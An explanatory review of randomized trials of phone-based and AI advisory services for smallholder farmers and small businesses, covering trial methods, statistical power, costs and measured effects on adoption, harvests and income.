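# What randomized trials show about AI advice for small farmers and small firms

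## What are these tools, and what can a trial of one show?

Digital advisory services give farming or business advice by phone to people who seldom meet a human adviser, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. Many of these users are smallholders, who usually farm less than two hectares, mostly with family labour. Others run a market stall, shop or workshop, often alone. Governments, charities and companies have offered advice by text message and recorded call for well over a decade. Since 2023, some have offered it through chatbots built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Economists have tested a number of these services in randomized trials, which choose at random who is offered the service so that researchers can attribute later differences between those people and the rest to the service.

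### Why advisers are scarce

Farmers traditionally get outside advice through extension, the public or charitable service that sends agents to visit them. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, estimate that low- and middle-income countries have about 400,000 government agents, with more than 1,000 farmers per agent in many places. Nigeria had one agent for every 6,446 farming households in 2024, compared with a recommended one for every 800, according to national figures in Africa Sustainability Matters' *Nigeria’s digital agriculture push aims to transform extension services*. Kenya has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers, according to Pethe (2026) in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*.

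These ratios are rough. For India, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives one extension worker per 5,000 farmers and a staff of about 120,000, while Pethe gives one per 1,150 and a staff of 200,000. Multiplying each pair gives about 600 million farmers for the first and 230 million for the second, so the two ratios cannot cover the same people. Asking farmers whether anyone advised them is more informative. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach note that only 6% in India reported any advice from an extension agent in the past year, and that 70% distrusted what agents recommend.

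Shops that sell seed, fertilizer and pesticide provide some of the missing advice, but their income depends on what they recommend. According to Agrilinks' *Understanding the Complicated Role of Input Suppliers in Agricultural Extension*, dealers may push worthless soil treatments or more fertilizer than is profitable for the farmer. They have little reason to suggest changes in method that require no purchase, and they tend to pass over farmers with no money to spend.

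For small firms, the obstacle is price. *What are we learning from business training and entrepreneurship evaluations* (McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013) reviews trials of classroom courses, some of them for women whose businesses earned about a dollar a day. The cheapest course cost $21 per person to run, about three weeks' profit for one of these women. The most expensive, for larger workshops, cost more than $400. A woman earning a dollar a day could not afford a personal mentor unless somebody else paid.

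### Four kinds of tool

A push message is a text or recorded call that a service uses to send the same unrequested advice to many people. It works on the cheapest handset, but the sender has to guess what the farmer needs to know that week.

Farmers call a hotline when they want advice, and either pick from a recorded menu or leave a question for an agronomist. Many services combine a hotline with messages sent to farmers. Ama Krushi, which the government of the Indian state of Odisha built with the non-profit Precision Development, has a hotline and also sends weekly voice messages. According to *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex article by the service's own evaluators, it serves close to 7 million farmers at a yearly cost of $0.15 each, while the World Bank puts in-person extension at $30 to $35.

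Other apps compute a recommendation. The user, or an agent acting for them, enters facts such as crop and location, and the program applies a fixed model to return a sowing date or a fertilizer dose. The advice fits the place better than a broadcast can, but the app can answer only the questions its designers foresaw, and it usually requires a smartphone and a user who can read.

An AI adviser is a chat or voice tool that uses a large language model to answer a user's own questions. One example is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, which farmers and extension workers use in several countries. A farmer can ask in her own language, send a photograph of a diseased leaf, and ask again if the reply is unclear. Developers commonly connect the model to vetted documents to keep its answers accurate, but the model writes each reply afresh, and no agronomist checks it before it arrives.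 Unlike a trial of push messages, where the text is known in advance, a trial of an AI adviser tests the tool together with whatever its users think to ask, and two people with the same app may get quite different advice.

### From reach to profit

Advice by phone raises a farmer's income only if several steps happen in order. The service has to reach her, and she has to use it by listening, reading or asking. She has to understand the advice and then adopt it, which means putting the recommended practice or input to use on the farm. Adoption has to raise the yield, and the extra harvest has to be worth more than the extra inputs and labour. For a shopkeeper, the last steps are sales and profit.

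Operators tend to report reach because it is easy to count, but registrations and downloads do not show what farmers experience, as the survey firm 60 Decibels points out in *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025). Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach collected cases in which advice was available but farmers did not hear it or understand it. Some farmers ignore messages from unknown numbers because they get so much spam. At one government helpline in Africa, 52% of callers got as far as the advice when they had to answer registration questions first, and 63% did after the operators moved the questions later. Indian states issued cards with local soil test results, but only 8% of farmers understood them. A simpler design, with an explanation by phone, raised that to at least 40%.

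Farmers may also understand advice and still not follow it. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and learns from an app that fall armyworm, a caterpillar, is eating it. The app recommends a spray that she cannot afford. A lack of credit, crop insurance or stock in shops can stop a farmer who knows what to do.

The later links vary with place and season. Lime, which reduces soil acidity, raised maize yields on experimental plots in Kenya by 5% to 75%, depending on the area, soil and dose. A farmer who harvests more may still earn less if the lime and labour cost more than the extra maize brings in.

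### How a trial makes a fair comparison

Comparing a tool's users with neighbours who do without it can overstate the tool's effect. The World Bank reports that users of Virtual Agronomist, an advisory tool in several African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbouring non-users. But it warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers, more willing to take risks, or closer to a supply of fertilizer, so they might have had higher yields even without the tool.

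Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers draw lots to decide who gets the offer, and in a large enough sample the two groups start out alike, on average, even in qualities that no survey measures. They then compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The difference in mean outcome estimates the average effect of the offer. Comparing only the users would bring the problem back, because they chose to use the tool. The share of people offered a tool who use it is called take-up.

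However, advice can spread to the comparison group. In an Indian trial of phone advice, farmers outside the service learned from farmers using it. Such sharing helps the comparison group and shrinks the measured effect. Among shops, the measured effect can instead be too large if advised shops take customers from unadvised ones in the same market. To limit contact between the two groups, researchers often run a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns whole villages or groups rather than individuals. The trial registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* tests Farmer.Chat this way in 600 Kenyan villages.

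When researchers can't assign people at random, they can run a quasi-experiment, which uses an accident of timing or place to imitate random assignment. McKenzie and Woodruff include one, by Klinger and Schündeln, of a business course that selected its entrants through a competition. The method, regression discontinuity, compares applicants who scored just above a cut-off with those just below it, assuming that a difference of a point or two is mostly luck. It gives little direct evidence about applicants far from the cut-off.

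Even a fair lottery produces some difference between groups by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of effects that fit the data. Researchers compute the usual 95% interval by a method that captures the true effect in 95 trials out of 100. In *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025) pooled six text-message trials and found that the messages raised the share of farmers following the advice by 2 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 3. That range excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and it also excludes any large effect.

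An average can conceal opposite effects. If a tool raises profits by 10% in half of all firms and lowers them by 10% in the other half, and profits are similar in both halves, the average effect is about zero even though every firm was affected. Researchers therefore also estimate subgroup effects, the effects within one kind of user, and call effects that differ between subgroups heterogeneous. In a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for business owners, there was no detectable average effect, but weaker businesses did worse with the adviser. Detecting such differences takes a larger trial. To detect a difference between two equal halves that is as large as the average effect, a trial needs four times the sample. Testing many subgroups also makes false positives likely. Someone who tests a useless tool in twenty separate subgroups has roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant"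 effect.

Researchers usually guard against this by pre-registering their trials. Before they see the results, they file their planned outcomes, sample and comparisons in a public registry, so readers can later check which subgroups they meant to examine.

### Why profits are so noisy

Most owners of very small firms keep no books and mix household money with business money, so they guess when a survey asks for last month's profit. In *Measuring microenterprise profits*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2009) asked owners how much firms like theirs underreport sales, and had assistants observe firms on 15 or 16 randomly timed visits in a month. They concluded that firms underreport revenue by about 30%. Asking directly for profit gave a more accurate figure than calculating it from detailed questions about revenue and costs.

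Underreporting does limited harm if the treatment and control groups do it equally, but advice can change how people report. If a tool teaches book-keeping and its users go from hiding 30% of their revenue to hiding 20%, their reported revenue rises by 14% even if they sell nothing more. Farmers' reports carry a similar risk. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues found larger effects on lime use in surveys than in purchase records. In one project, farmers whose answers did not match the records were more likely to name sellers who had not stocked lime at the time.

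Profits also vary from month to month for reasons unrelated to advice. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends surveying the same firms several times at short intervals to average out this variation. Rain causes similar variation on farms, but harvests come only once or twice a year, which leaves fewer chances to average it out.

### How many farmers does it take?

Suppose a push-message service reaches every farmer offered it, 60% of them listen, 20% of the listeners act on the advice, and acting raises yield by 15%. The average gain in yield is 0.60 × 0.20 × 15%, or 1.8%, because 12% of the farmers gain 15% and the other 88% gain nothing.

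How large a trial could detect this depends on how much yields differ between farmers anyway. The measure of that spread is the standard deviation (s.d.); say it is half the mean yield. Researchers also have to choose the trial's power, its probability of detecting an effect that really exists, and the convention is 80%. With two equal groups, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that specializes in randomized trials, becomes:

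farmers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 ÷ 1.8)² ≈ 12,100

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last bracket is the s.d. divided by the effect, both as percentages of mean yield. Because it is squared, the trial needs many more farmers when some of those offered the service don't act on it, which lowers the average effect. If they all acted on it, the effect would be 15% and about 175 farmers per group would be enough.

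The figure of 12,100 farmers per group assumes that the trial randomizes farmers individually. A trial that randomizes whole villages needs more. Neighbours share soil, rain and markets, so a second farmer from the same village adds less information than one from elsewhere. J-PAL's correction is to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of farmers per village and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between villages. With 50 farmers per village and an ICC of 0.07, the multiplier is 4.4, and the trial needs more than 50,000 farmers per group.

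Earlier steps, such as adoption, are much easier to test. If a fifth of the comparison group already follows the practice and the messages add the same 12 percentage points, a little over 200 farmers per group are enough to detect the change, again assuming simple randomization. This is one reason many more findings concern adoption than profit.

A trial with 500 farmers in each group, which is not small by the standards of the field, has about a 9% chance of detecting the 1.8% gain. Even if its estimate were exactly right, the confidence interval would run from a loss of 4.4% to a gain of 8%, so the result would not be statistically significant. An estimated gain has to exceed 6.2% to count as significant in this trial. That is more than three times the true gain, so a significant gain found in a trial of this size is likely to be an exaggeration.

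Studies of business training have had this problem for years. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog reports that only two of the studies McKenzie and Woodruff examined had 80% power to detect a 25% rise in profit, though a rise that big would repay perhaps three-quarters of the cost of an average course within a year. None had that power to detect a 25% rise in revenue. Incomplete take-up also made effects harder to detect. On average, about 65% of those offered a course attended, which alone multiplies the necessary sample by 2.4.

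This error matters more with cheap tools, because even a tiny gain can exceed their cost. On a harvest worth $400, a gain of 1.8% is $7.20, many times the yearly cost of a service like Ama Krushi, even if part of the gain goes on extra inputs. So a null result (one with no statistically significant effect) from a small trial is often weak evidence that a tool isn't worth its cost. The test is whether the confidence interval still includes a gain that would cover that cost, and in the 500-farmer trial it plainly does.

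## Do messages to farmers' phones change what they do and earn?

Single trials of phone advice are usually too small to detect a modest gain, but pooling several can help. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled the trials available in 2019, and researchers still quote their estimates. Digital advice raised yields by about 4% on average and the odds that farmers bought a recommended input by 22%. The purchase estimate rests on a lot of evidence, much more than the yield estimate does.

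### Texts about lime and fertilizer

The figure for purchases comes from six trials of text messages, run between 2015 and 2019 with about 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues published the full results in 2025. A Kenyan public research agency ran one of the programmes. The non-profits Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that supplies inputs to farmers on credit, ran three. All six programmes promoted lime, which few farmers in the area had ever used, and four also recommended particular fertilizers. Some farmers received a single text and others as many as 28 in a season.

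The researchers measured purchases instead of relying on what farmers reported. One Acre Fund had its own order records. In the other three programmes, farmers in both the treatment and comparison groups received discount coupons for lime and fertilizer, and local shops recorded who used them.

The final estimates are a 19% rise in the odds for lime alone and a 22% rise (95% interval 16% to 29%) for all the recommended inputs together. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 10 farmers in 100 buy lime, the odds are 10 to 90, and raising them by 22% brings the number of buyers to about 12.

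The results differed across the six trials, but the differences in proportional effects could be due to chance. The odds of buying lime fell by 13% in the smallest trial, which had 773 farmers, and rose by 38% in a trial with 4,884. The effect was statistically significant in four trials but not in the other two. However, the interval for the smallest trial was wide, from a fall of 47% to a rise of 42%, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the texts had the same proportional effect in all six, though a test with only six trials would miss moderate differences. The effects did differ in percentage points, partly because the share of comparison farmers who followed the lime advice anyway ranged from 4% to 32%.

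The texts seem to have worked more as reminders than as lessons. They did raise the share of farmers who knew that lime treats acid soil by 8 percentage points, but farmers who had never heard of lime responded no more strongly than those who had. The effect on purchases also faded. One season after the texts stopped, the odds of buying lime were only 6% higher in the treatment group, which could be chance. Among farmers who got texts for a second season, the odds were 29% higher. Sending a message twice worked better than sending it once, but further repeats had no detectable added effect. Describing a higher yield rather than a lost one made no consistent difference.

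One trial added a phone call from a field officer who could answer questions. The call made farmers more aware of lime but did not lead more of them to buy it. Only 13% of farmers who could request a call did so. Among One Acre Fund farmers who got texts, fewer than 1% called the free hotline offered with the messages.

Some of the benefit went to farmers who received no texts. In some Rwandan farmer groups, the researchers texted only half the phone owners, and the odds of buying lime rose by 14% among the other half. They did not find this effect consistently in the Kenyan programmes.

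### What a text costs and what it earns

A text cost the medium-sized programmes about one cent, and bulk prices are about a tenth of that. At one cent each, three texts about lime cost $0.03 per farmer. They persuade about 2 farmers in 100 to try lime, which works out to $1.50 for each farmer persuaded. The Kenyan research agency also held field days, where farmers could inspect test plots. Field days raised lime purchases by 3.8 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the texts, but they cost $9 per farmer attending. Even if only a fifth of that counts as the cost of teaching about lime, field days cost $38 to $46 for each farmer persuaded.

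None of the six trials measured yields or profits, so Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues estimated the gain indirectly. In agronomic trials in the region, 10 kg of lime added about 10.3 kg of maize. After paying for the lime, its application and the extra work at harvest, a farmer gains about $2.10. The texts led the average farmer to buy 1.18 kg more lime, so the average gain is about $0.25, or eight times the cost of three texts. For fertilizer, the average gain is $0.07, against $0.04 for four texts. If the texts are bought at bulk prices, seven texts covering both inputs return up to 46 times their cost.

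The ratio is so high because the cost is less than one cent. The gain is about 32 cents per farmer per season, and it is uncertain, since the interval for extra lime runs from 0.1 kg to 2.27 kg. At the bottom of that range, the gain is about 2 cents, which is seven times the bulk price but less than the price of three texts at a cent each. The calculation also assumes that lime works as well in farmers' fields as in the agronomists' trial plots.

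The ratio also leaves out fixed costs such as testing soils, writing the messages and employing staff. If these came to $100,000 for a season, then at 32 cents per farmer the service would have to reach more than 300,000 farmers, over twice the number in all six trials, before the gains covered its costs. A ministry or phone company that already has millions of farmers' numbers could easily reach that many, but a small charity probably could not.

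### The evidence behind the 4%

Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach drew their yield figure from eight estimates in six studies. Four involve some in-person contact, such as an extension worker who brings a video or enters a farmer's details in an app. The other four concern advice delivered entirely by phone, and they come from only two services, one for sugarcane growers in Kenya and one for cotton growers in India.

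The sugarcane project covered about 2,000 farmers in western Kenya, according to J-PAL's *Contract Farming, Technology Adoption and Agricultural Productivity*. The farmers grow cane under contract to a sugar company, which supplies their fertilizer and deducts its cost when it pays for the crop. In *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (2013), Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues reported that texts with farming advice raised yields by 11.5%. The gain came mostly from farmers who had no training in agronomy and little contact with the company's staff. But in *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance* (2017), Casaburi and Kremer reported that the company's advice texts had no significant effect on yields in another trial, and they could not yet explain the difference. It may be partly that the first trial overstated the gain, since significant results from trials of modest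 size tend to be exaggerated. The later trial may also have included fewer farmers who lacked training.

In the same setting, letting farmers report problems by phone had a clearer effect. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach describe a hotline on which cane growers could report that their fertilizer had not arrived. It cut late deliveries by 23% and missed deliveries by 54%. Neighbours benefited too, because the company delivers to adjoining farms at the same time.

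The Indian service, Avaaj Otalo, was a voice hotline for cotton growers in Gujarat. Farmers could record a question and later hear an agronomist's answer, or listen to answers given to other farmers. The service also sent a weekly recorded message about weather and crops. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, followed 1,200 households in 40 villages for two years. They gave 400 households free access to the hotline, gave another 400 the hotline plus a yearly session with an extension worker, and kept 400 as a comparison group.

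Nearly 90% of farmers with access to the service called in over the two years, and 40% asked a question, most often about pests. Farmers spent an average of seven hours on the service, including the weekly messages, though a tenth of users accounted for 70% of the time spent on incoming calls. Farmers' average rating of their trust in advice by phone rose from almost 0 to more than 6 out of 10.

Farming changed less. An index of recommended inputs for cotton rose by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move the median farmer to about the 55th percentile. The clearest change was in the choice of seed. Cole and Fernando warn that the changes in inputs are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes they tested. They found no systematic gain in yield or profit. The estimated effect on cotton yield was positive in the first year and negative in the second, and neither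 was significant. They conclude that the trial was probably too small to detect an effect on yield or profit.

At the end, they offered farmers a nine-month subscription. The average farmer would pay about $2, while the service cost $7 to provide. The advice may have been worth more than farmers would pay, since they can get it free from a neighbour who subscribes, and harvests vary so much that farmers find it hard to tell good advice from bad even after following it. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach argue that subscriptions will therefore never reach most of the farmers who would benefit, and that governments or donors should pay instead. The cost per farmer falls steeply as a service grows. Ama Krushi, which Precision Development modelled on the Gujarat hotline, cost about $2 per farmer a year when it served almost 600,000 farmers, according to Cole and Fernando.

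### A larger trial in Odisha

The most informative trial of how phone advice affects harvests also tested Ama Krushi. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,675 rice farmers in five districts of Odisha that the service had not yet widely reached, and invited a random half to register. They surveyed 5,204 farmers, those who joined in 2021, after two successive main seasons. In the first season, the average treated farmer answered 55% of the calls and listened to about half of each message.

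Farmers' use of recommended practices rose by 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the year and the index. Yield rose by 1.7% and the total rice harvest by 4.1%, or about 100 kg per farmer. The harvest gain was estimated more precisely than the yield gain. Harvests grew more than yields partly because farmers who had low yields before the trial planted more land, which could account for about 60% of the increase in their harvest.

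The advice helped most in some kinds of bad weather. Across the whole sample, farmers with the service were about 10% less likely to lose more than half their crop in the second year. In areas flooded by heavy rain in 2021, farmers with the service had harvests about 9% higher. In areas short of rain in 2022, severe crop loss was 21% less common among them. But where a river burst its banks early in the 2022 season, the service made almost no difference. Nobody had warned farmers of that flood, and there may have been little they could do about it anyway. The trial was not designed to compare kinds of weather, so these results need confirming, although the results for harvests after heavy rain and for crop loss in dry areas remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

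The effect on profit is uncertain. The researchers collected data on costs and sales from 1,929 farmers after the first season. Profit was about 4% higher in the treatment group, but the confidence interval ran from 1,493 rupees lower to 2,146 rupees higher (roughly -$20 to +$29). The researchers had calculated beforehand that measuring profit precisely would take about ten times as many farmers.

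The researchers also checked the farmers' reports against satellite images, using a model fitted to samples of rice cut and weighed in the fields. The satellite estimates of yield were higher for treated farmers in the first year but no different in the second. Their explanation is that they mapped each plot only once, at the start, and farmers did not plant the same area every season. That is plausible, but the only evidence for the second year's yield gain is still the farmers' own reports.

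Many of the researchers behind these results have ties to Precision Development. Kremer and Cole sit on its board, and two of the four researchers on the Odisha trial work for it. They registered their trials, and they have published disappointing results as well as good ones, as the Gujarat paper shows. Still, most of the best evidence on push messages comes from a small group of people who also helped build the services.

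### Recorded lessons in Mali and Nepal

Independent teams have tested recorded calls elsewhere, including in southern Mali, where insecurity makes it hard for extension workers to travel. In *From advice to action*, Grovermann, Wossen and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 40 of 80 villages to receive seven recorded lessons over six weeks in late 2022. The lessons were stories in Bambara, the local language, about composting, mulching (covering the soil with plant material), growing crops together and controlling pests with fewer chemicals. Each ended with a quiz that farmers answered on their phone keypads. Of the 239 farmers assigned to the lessons, 195 picked up.

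Offering farmers the lessons raised awareness, confidence, information sharing and adoption by 12% to 97%, depending on the practice and the outcome. Adoption rose most for mulching and pest control. These are proportional increases, so a large percentage can come from a small starting point. Researchers can measure awareness and confidence only by asking, and farmers who have just listened to six weeks of lessons may give the answers they think researchers want. The team left yield and income out of the study, reasoning that they take longer to change.

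In Nepal, recorded calls worked less well than a smartphone app or in-person training. In *Getting the message out*, Giulivi, Harou and colleagues randomly assigned 60 farming cooperatives to radio messages, recorded calls, the app, the training or a comparison group. All four methods gave the same advice about when to fertilize maize, and all 900 farmers in the trial had access to a radio and a smartphone. On average, only the app and the training led more farmers to follow the advice on urea, a nitrogen fertilizer that farmers apply once the plants are growing. The increase was 6% to 8% for the app and 10% to 13% for the training, depending on the analysis. No method changed the use of the more expensive fertilizer that farmers apply at planting. The researchers suspect that its price put farmers off, or that the messages did not match when farmers actually planted.

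### Messages about prices and selling

Farmers can also earn more by selling the same harvest better, so some services send them market news. Trials of price information have had mixed results. In the best-known trial to find no effect, Fafchamps and Minten tested a service in India that texted farmers prices, weather forecasts and crop advice. According to Cole and colleagues, the service did not change how farmers grew their crops, how much they lost or what they sold. Trials in Colombia and elsewhere in India also found no effect on the prices farmers received. But market information raised prices for some crops by 7% to 10% in Uganda and Ghana, according to *Impact of Market Information on Cashew Producers in Guinea-Bissau* (Álvarez Pereira, Schinaia and colleagues, 2022). One explanation for the failures is that farmers who read poorly could not use the texts.

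Álvarez Pereira and colleagues therefore used voice messages as well as texts. In a trial with 1,988 cashew growers in 290 villages, they randomly chose villages and then growers within those villages to receive the messages. Cashews were the main source of income for 80% of the growers, and the typical grower sold the whole crop in a single sale, so timing mattered a lot. From April to October 2020, treated growers received a weekly message with the range of prices across the country, market news and advice on when to sell.

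Treated growers spread their sales over more transactions and earned 21% more from sales and barter than the comparison group. Their prices were no higher, though better timing should have raised them, so the extra money must have come mostly from selling or bartering more nuts. Growers showed no sign of having changed buyers, sold in other places or bargained harder. The interviews took place in April and May 2021, up to a year after the sales, and the season had coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A 21% gain is very large for a weekly message, and without a clear explanation it is hard to know whether to expect it again.

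In Malawi, Ragasa, Ma and Hami (2024), in *Farmer Groups as ICT Hubs*, randomly assigned 59 of 118 farmer groups in five districts to receive a package of text messages, videos, help setting up radio listening clubs, encouragement to use a call centre, and help selling their crops together. After 18 months, households in these groups had sold about $65 more in crops than the comparison households, but their productivity was no higher. Most of the gain came from two districts, Kasungu and Nkhota-kota, where farmers sold more rice, soybean and groundnut and got better prices by selling collectively.

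The trial cannot separate the effect of the messages from that of the help with selling, because every treated group was offered both. The better prices suggest that the help with selling was responsible. Few members took up the digital services, which Ragasa and colleagues think is why the overall effects were small.

### When the phone signal itself arrives

Most trials of messages involve farmers who already have phones. To learn what happens when a phone signal first reaches an area, economists have mostly used quasi-experiments, because phone towers aren't placed at random. In the classic case, fishermen in southern India who got mobile phones could call several markets while still at sea and land their catch where the price was highest. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach report that profits rose by 8% and consumer prices fell by 4%, because fewer fish went to waste. The price information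 was valuable because the fishermen could steer to another port. Cashew growers in Guinea-Bissau made 97% of their sales at home or elsewhere in the village, so news of a better price in another region was of little use to them.

Gupta, Ponticelli and Tesei studied Indian villages that gained mobile coverage, and with it easy access to a free national call centre for farmers. They compared rural areas that gained coverage from new towers with similar areas that did not. They also compared areas by language, because many Indian farmers do not speak the language in which the call centre's advisers answer. New coverage raised productivity and the use of high-yielding seed more where farmers and advisers shared a language. Farmers who can't talk to the advisers still get the other benefits of a phone, such as calls to traders and relatives, so this difference is evidence that the advice itself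 mattered. Coverage was not assigned at random, so the result depends on the assumption that the areas would otherwise have developed alike.

### Why practices change more often than harvests or incomes

The trials of farming advice show a consistent order. Practices usually change, harvests change sometimes, and a clear gain in income is rare.

| Service | What farmers did | Harvest | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
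| Texts on lime and fertilizer, Kenya and Rwanda (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues) | Purchases up 2 points | Not measured | Not measured |
| Voice hotline, Gujarat (Cole and Fernando) | Cotton inputs up 0.13 s.d. | No systematic gain in yield | No systematic gain in profit |
| Voice messages and hotline, Odisha (Cole and colleagues) | Practices up 0.05 to 0.11 s.d. | Yield up 1.7%, harvest up 4.1% | Profit too imprecise to tell |
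| Recorded lessons, Mali (Grovermann and colleagues) | Adoption up, most for mulching and pest control | Not measured | Not measured |
| Messages and group selling, Malawi (Ragasa and colleagues) | A few practices changed, in two districts | No gain in productivity | Crop sales up $65 |
| Market messages, Guinea-Bissau (Álvarez Pereira and colleagues) | Sold in more transactions | Not the aim | Revenue up 21% |

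Part of the reason is that most trials are too small to detect the slight average gain in yield that messages bring. Another is that some trials measure only adoption, so they can't detect an effect on yield, which is why two of the six rows in the table are empty.

Extra inputs also cost money, and the fertilizer estimates for East Africa suggest that farmers may keep little of the added revenue. Another 10 kg of fertilizer produces about 24.8 kg more maize, but it costs about $7.40 to buy, transport and apply, leaving the farmer about $1.60. Because costs take roughly four-fifths of the extra revenue, the profit would disappear if the maize responded a fifth less than expected. A survey would still record that the farmer had adopted the advice and harvested more. In Gujarat, farmers with the hotline spent more on seed and irrigation, but the researchers could not find a reliable gain in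 yield to cover the extra spending.

Profit is also harder to measure than revenue or cost, because it is the difference between the two and includes the errors in both. Suppose a farmer earns $400 from a crop and spends $280, for a profit of $120. If a survey typically misses revenue by $80 and cost by $60, and the two errors are unrelated, the typical error in profit is the square root of 80² + 60², or $100. Errors of about a fifth in revenue and cost therefore produce an error of more than four-fifths in profit. If advice raises revenue and costs by 4% each, profit rises by $4.80, which is far smaller than the $100 error.

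Weather adds another difficulty, because a good practice can fail in a year of bad weather. In Odisha, the same service was associated with a much larger harvest in places with heavy rain but no gain where the river flooded. A trial that covers one or two seasons measures the value of the advice only in those seasons. Adoption is a steadier outcome, because a farmer who buys the recommended seed has adopted the practice regardless of later rain.

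The results from Malawi and Guinea-Bissau do not fit the order, since sales rose there without a measured gain in yield. Both services tried to change how farmers sold their crops, which can raise income without a larger harvest. Neither trial shows that profit rose as much as sales, because a household that sells more of its crop may be keeping less of it to eat.

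## Does advice fitted to one farm work better than general advice?

The main argument for AI advisers is that, unlike push messages, they can fit advice to the person asking. This is an advantage only if farmers gain more from advice fitted to their own farm than from good general advice, and researchers began testing that before chatbots were common.

Advice fitted to one farm could plausibly work better because farms differ a lot. Extension services usually recommend one dose of fertilizer for a whole region. In the maize belt of northern Nigeria, the recommended dose is 120 kg of nitrogen, 60 kg of phosphate and 60 kg of potash per hectare, on any soil. Even if that dose is right on average, it is too much for some fields and too little for others. A farmer who buys the recommended fertilizer and harvests little extra may not trust the next recommendation.

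### Fertilizer advice for rice

RiceAdvice is an Android app that calculates a fertilizer plan for one rice field. It asks roughly 20 questions on topics including location, water supply, rice variety, usual yield and local fertilizer prices. An extension worker and the farmer agree on a target yield, usually about a tonne per hectare above normal, that takes into account what the farmer can afford. The app then recommends which fertilizers to use, how much and when.

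Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021), in *One Size Fits All?*, tested the app with 700 households in 35 villages of Kano State, Nigeria. They randomly assigned 17 villages to the government's general recommendation, 13 to the app's advice, and 5 to the app's advice plus all the fertilizer it recommended for free. Extension agents visited farms in every group two to four times a season, so the visits can't explain the differences between groups.

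Advice alone raised yields by 7%, or 250 kg per hectare, and profit by 10%, or $120 per hectare, according to *RiceAdvice*, a brief from AfricaRice, the research centre that developed the app. The gain came from using fertilizer better. Farmers in all three groups used about the same total amount, but those with the app adjusted their use up or down towards their own recommendation, changed the balance between urea and compound fertilizer, and applied the compound fertilizer earlier.

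Farmers who also got free fertilizer did much better. Their yields rose by 20% and profit by 23%, or $275 per hectare, after the researchers subtracted what the fertilizer would have cost. Since their total fertilizer use was also about average, the extra gain may have come from having the right products at the right time, which other farmers could not always afford or find. But this group had only five villages, so one unusually good village could have raised the average gain a lot.

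The brief also contains an estimate that Kano would gain $59 million if all of its 124,000 rice farmers used the app. At the average rice area of 0.87 hectares, a gain of $120 per hectare comes to about $13 million a season. The total reaches $59 million only with the gain of $275 per hectare in each of two seasons, and farmers gained that much only when they received free fertilizer with the advice.

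### Fertilizer advice for maize

In *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues ran a similar trial with 792 maize-growing households in 99 Nigerian villages. Extension agents used an app called Nutrient Expert to calculate a fertilizer dose for each household's main maize plot and the expected profit. In a third of the villages, the agents gave farmers this advice. In another third, they also showed how the profit would change if maize prices were low, medium or high, based on eight or nine years of market records. Farmers in the remaining villages got the general dose.

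After two years, farmers who had seen the range of prices used about 15 kg (15%) more nutrients per hectare than the comparison group. Their yields were 0.37 tonnes (17%) higher, and their net revenue was about $69 per hectare (14%) higher. Farmers who got the advice without the price range had yields 0.19 tonnes (9%) higher, with no detectable change in fertilizer use or net revenue. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same farmers, also reports lower greenhouse gas emissions relative to output.

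As in Kano, much of the gain seems to have come from better use of fertilizer. The agents advised farmers to combine it with manure, split the nitrogen into several applications, apply some fertilizer at sowing and place it next to each plant. The advice raised the share of farmers doing each of these by 10 to 23 percentage points. But these recommendations were the same for every farm, and only the dose and the mix of products were fitted to the plot. The comparison farmers got no advice on method. The trial therefore shows that full advice works better than a dose alone, but not how much of the gain came from fitting the advice to the plot. Oyinbo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate group given only the advice on method would have allowed stronger conclusions.

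The recommended doses suggest that fitting the advice added little. The general recommendation totals 240 kg of nutrients per hectare. Among farmers who got the advice without the price range, the app's first-year recommendations averaged 242 kg. Those farmers had been using 93 kg. The app's doses varied between plots, but their standard deviation was 72 kg, about half the gap between what farmers had been using and what either method recommended.

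By a rough calculation, following the general dose would have removed about 83% of the loss from wrong doses, leaving 17% for the fitted doses to remove. This assumes that the app's dose is right for each plot and that the loss grows with the square of the error, a common approximation. The average squared error is then the square of the mean gap from the app's dose plus the square of the gap's standard deviation. That is 149² + 89², or about 30,100, for the farmers' old practice and 2² + 72², or about 5,200, for the general dose. The approximation is crude this far from the best dose, but the two shares are so unequal that a moderate error would not change which is larger.

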